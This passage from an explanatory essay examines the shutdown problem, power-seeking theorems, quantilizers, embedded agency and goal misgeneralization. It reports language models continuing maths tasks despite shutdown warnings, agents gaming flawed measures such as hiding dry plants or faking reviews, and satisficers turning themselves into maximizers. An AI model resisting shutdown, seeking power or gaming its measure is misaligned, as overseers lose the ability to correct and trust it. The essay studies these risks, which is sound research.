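His own solution is to give up completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown gives the agent 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it shuts down early, and 3 rather than 2 if it shuts down late. Allowing shutdown is better either way, so the agent does that. The argument assumes that, for any given length of life, resisting always leaves the agent with less. It also assumes that the agent thinks every length of life is possible whatever it does, because otherwise it might choose at random between resisting and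 not.

Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, this agent would act like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. An observer could therefore predict the agent very well by modeling it as a maximizer, even though it doesn't resist shutdown. This is a counterexample to step 4, because whether a maximizer resists shutdown depends on what it maximizes and what it believes.

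Agents with no tendency towards shorter or longer lives may perform much worse than ordinary ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses simple agents of this kind that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in a small grid. If a short life allows one coin and a long life allows ten, such an agent picks each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets ten. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, that in both cases he would rather have kept his money, and that he therefore shouldn't pay his taxes. Thornley replies to a similar objection that the agent doesn't prefer a good long life to a bad short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent still collects fewer coins for its owner.

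A heuristic agent can also resist shutdown without maximizing anything. If the vacuum cleaner follows the rule "move away from anything that gets in your way", it may well roll away from its owner's hand. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions also told them to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 and o3 resisted in 0% and 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Like the vacuum cleaner, the models may simply have been following an instruction, in their case to finish the task.

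Thorstad adds that a request to shut down can change what even a maximizer should do. His example is his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want would treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Thornley's theorem neither rules out such an agent nor gives a reason to expect one.

### Seeking power without maximizing

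Money, allies and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so an ideal maximizer has a reason to seek them. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021, showing that for most reward functions in certain environments, the best policy keeps options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't maximize.

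In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. We can work out how often different rules lead to a fruit across all six:

| Rule | Average chance of a fruit |
|---|---|
| Take the ending with the highest utility | 67% |
| Take the ending with the lowest utility | 67% |
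| Pick at random among endings worth at least 3 | 67% |
| Pick at random among all endings | 67% |
| Consider the ghost first, and take the first ending worth at least 3 | 33% |

Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *retargetable* if, whenever it favours the ghost, a change such as swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry can make it favour a fruit. They prove that any rule whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities is retargetable. If staying alive leads to 500 times as many endings as dying, at least 500 times as many assignments of utility make such a rule favour staying alive as make it favour dying.

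The third row is their version of satisficing, and the last row is Simon's. The ghost is satisfactory in four of the six assignments, so an agent that considers it first usually dies. The theorem doesn't cover Simon's rule, because its choices depend on the order of the options as well as their utilities. It also doesn't cover a rule that ignores utilities, such as "always go left".

Power-seeking in this sense therefore requires much less than maximizing. It requires outcomes described in advance and choices that change in the right way when the utilities of those outcomes change. But the fourth row is a reason not to read too much into the result, since an agent that picks an ending at random also "tends to seek power" just because there are two fruits and one ghost.

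In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes this point against the 2021 theorem. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep in various ways and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems absurd, or we can learn little about what real agents will want by counting possible reward functions. He also notes that an agent can keep its options open without taking control from people. Taking control might leave it with fewer options, because there would be fewer others to interact with.

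Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build such an agent. To predict whether a particular agent will seek power, an observer needs a predictive model of that agent or knowledge of the rules it follows.

### Pushing a flawed measure too far

Another danger of ideal maximizers is that they exploit any gap between what people measure and what people want. Thorstad mentions a program that earned rewards for having few visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to stop watering and put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry plants.

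One possible remedy is to optimize less strongly. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take, ranks those actions by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top part of the distribution. A quantilizer is neither a maximizer nor a heuristic agent, since it still compares utilities.

Suppose a hotel lets a program choose how to raise its guest ratings. Most things the staff would normally try do a little good. Writing fake reviews gives the best ratings, but the hotel gets caught and loses far more than it gains:

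| Plan | How often staff choose it | Effect on ratings | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvement | 80% | 50 | 50 |
| Excellent improvement | 19.9% | 80 | 80 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1% | 100 | −1,000 |

The program sees only the effect on ratings. Its results depend on its rule:

| Rule | Chance of fake reviews | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| Choose as the staff do | 0.1% | 54.9 |
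| Maximizer | 100% | −1,000 |
| Satisficer, at least 75, considers plans as often as staff choose them | 0.5% | 74.6 |
| Satisficer, at least 75, considers the cheapest plan first (fake reviews) | 100% | −1,000 |
| Satisficer, at least 90 | 100% | −1,000 |
| Quantilizer, top 20% | 0.5% | 74.6 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | −28 |

The satisficer can do as well as the quantilizer, but only with a moderate aspiration level and a safe order of search. Whatever the order, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 20% can't choose any plan more than five times as often as the staff do, so its expected harm is at most five times theirs. This limit is useful only if the staff rarely do terrible things, and the risk still adds up over many decisions. If the program has a 0.5% chance of writing fake reviews each time it chooses, it has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent choices.

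A simpler heuristic agent might offer a free drink to every guest who complains. It can't exploit the ratings, because its rule doesn't use them. But if a hotel chain tries 100 such rules, including "delete bad reviews", and keeps whichever gets the highest ratings, the deletion rule may well win. The agent that follows it isn't maximizing anything, but it does the same damage as a maximizer would. For this problem, how strongly someone selects on the flawed measure matters more than whether the agent can be represented as a maximizer.

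### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued that satisficing gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a satisficer wants a plan with an expected score of at least 75 and can modify itself. One available plan is to become a maximizer of that score. A maximizer would expect to score at least as well as a satisficer, so if any plan is good enough, becoming a maximizer normally is too. It may also be the easiest plan to find, because it leaves all the difficult decisions to the maximizer.

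An obvious reply is that even if a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, it has no reason to become one either. If the first satisfactory plan it finds is to offer guests a free breakfast, it will take that plan and stop looking.

The weaker claim is still worrying for an agent that makes many decisions. If 1% of the satisfactory plans it finds involve turning itself into a maximizer, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 decisions. The change is also hard to undo, since a maximizer has a reason to stay one. Making such plans rarer helps, and a quantilizer that imitates people would seldom choose one if people seldom do. An explicit ban might also help, but it would have to cover indirect versions, such as getting another program to do the maximizing.

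Armstrong's argument applies to satisficers that judge plans by their expected utility, including plans to change themselves. Simon's house seller compares each offer with $15,000. Her rule applies only to offers, so it doesn't cover replacing herself with an ideal bargainer. She might still choose a new rule if she reflects on how the sale is going, and Armstrong's argument then applies to the rule she uses to make that choice.

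### Reasoning about a world that contains the agent

The textbook maximizer stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game, and can consider every way that world could be. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant pointed out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that real agents are part of the world and smaller than it. For example, a robot with ten on-off memory cells has 1,024 possible states, while a room with 20 light switches has more than a million, so the robot can't store a separate description of each state of the room, let alone of a room that also contains the robot.

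Some worlds are too big for an agent to represent. This is a flaw in the theory for an ideal maximizer, but the normal situation for a heuristic agent, which can deal with it by using a rule that ignores information. The difficulty arises whether or not the agent is an as-if maximizer, because it comes from the world's size relative to the agent.

An embedded agent that uses heuristics may still have to predict its own later choices, decide which of its rules to trust, and act before it has finished working something out. An ideal maximizer would know at once that 1,000,001 is not prime, since this follows from arithmetic. Any other agent has to find the factors, 101 and 9,901, and may need to place a bet before it finds them.

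Levine describes one theory of how to do this, called *logical induction*. The reasoner gives every mathematical statement a price, as if it were a share that might turn out to be worthless, and revises the prices as proofs come in. The prices must not allow any trader with limited computing power and limited risk to make unlimited profits. This standard resembles the demand that nobody should be able to exploit an agent, but a reasoner with limited computing power can meet it. It permits temporary inconsistencies that an ideal maximizer would never have.

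Size also limits the theorem about the warehouse robot, because an agent competent at long goals everywhere would need to know the chances of far more events than it could store. Richens and colleagues conclude that their agents can succeed reliably only where it is feasible to learn how things work, and must otherwise learn as they go. Even a competent agent may know little about rare events, so its success on ordinary days is weak evidence that it is ready for unusual ones. If the door jams once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound for the first robot is 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the chance of a jam.

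### When the agent grows stronger or its surroundings change

The problems of resistance, power and flawed measures arise only if what is at stake affects what the agent does. For many heuristic agents it doesn't, and the most persuasive argument that simple rules remove these problems is that changing the agent's surroundings doesn't create such an effect. Levine describes a thermostat whose output someone has rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat calls for more heat and makes the room colder still. It now fails at its job and could make the room very uncomfortable, but it doesn't look for a way around the wiring or try to gain power.

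Thorstad makes a different argument about language models, which is that systems trained on a broad range of human knowledge are much less likely than simple ones to carry a badly stated goal to extremes. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up its research. A single answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more powerful model would do, but it does count against assuming that such a model would take every instruction literally.

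The opposing view is that rules look safe only while agents are weak and conditions are familiar. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning program, never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have made it go elsewhere. A program that explores well can learn to leave whenever the reward is outside. Turner and Tadepalli argue that present systems have similarly posed little danger because they couldn't carry out the long series of actions needed to stay switched on against people's wishes. They expect more capable training methods to remove that limitation.

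New surroundings can also show that an agent learned the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions a program trained to open chests with keys, which came to value collecting keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies this idea to shutdown. An agent in a situation unlike any in its training can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to will make a patient enough agent prefer to stay on. With nine such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If all of them fit the training equally well and are equally likely, the agent will choose to shut down at most one time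 in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one before. Learning carries over to similar cases, so an agent that has often obeyed requests to stop will probably obey an unfamiliar one. This argument is convincing for situations that resemble the training in the ways that matter, but less so for the first time an agent could prevent its own shutdown, because it has had no chance to learn not to use that ability.

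The theorem about the warehouse robot also gives some support to the opposing view. An accurate model of the world is useful for almost any goal, so an agent that has learned one in order to follow its instructions has most of what it would need to pursue something else, and it won't fail as harmlessly as the thermostat. Levine describes a related result by Richens and Everitt, that an agent that keeps succeeding when people change its surroundings must have learned the causes at work in them.

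The two views may therefore be right about different agents. A narrow rule usually stops working when conditions change, and the agent then no longer appears to pursue a goal. An agent that keeps working could have a goal that survives the change, or a large set of rules that happens to cover the new case. Researchers could look for such differences by rewiring the heating while giving the agent a way to disable its off switch. A simple thermostat would let the room get cold and ignore the switch. An agent that maximized warmth above all else would fix the heating and disable the switch if it expected someone to use it. An agent that fixed the heating but left the switch alone, even when someone reached for it, would be competent in new conditions without resisting shutdown.
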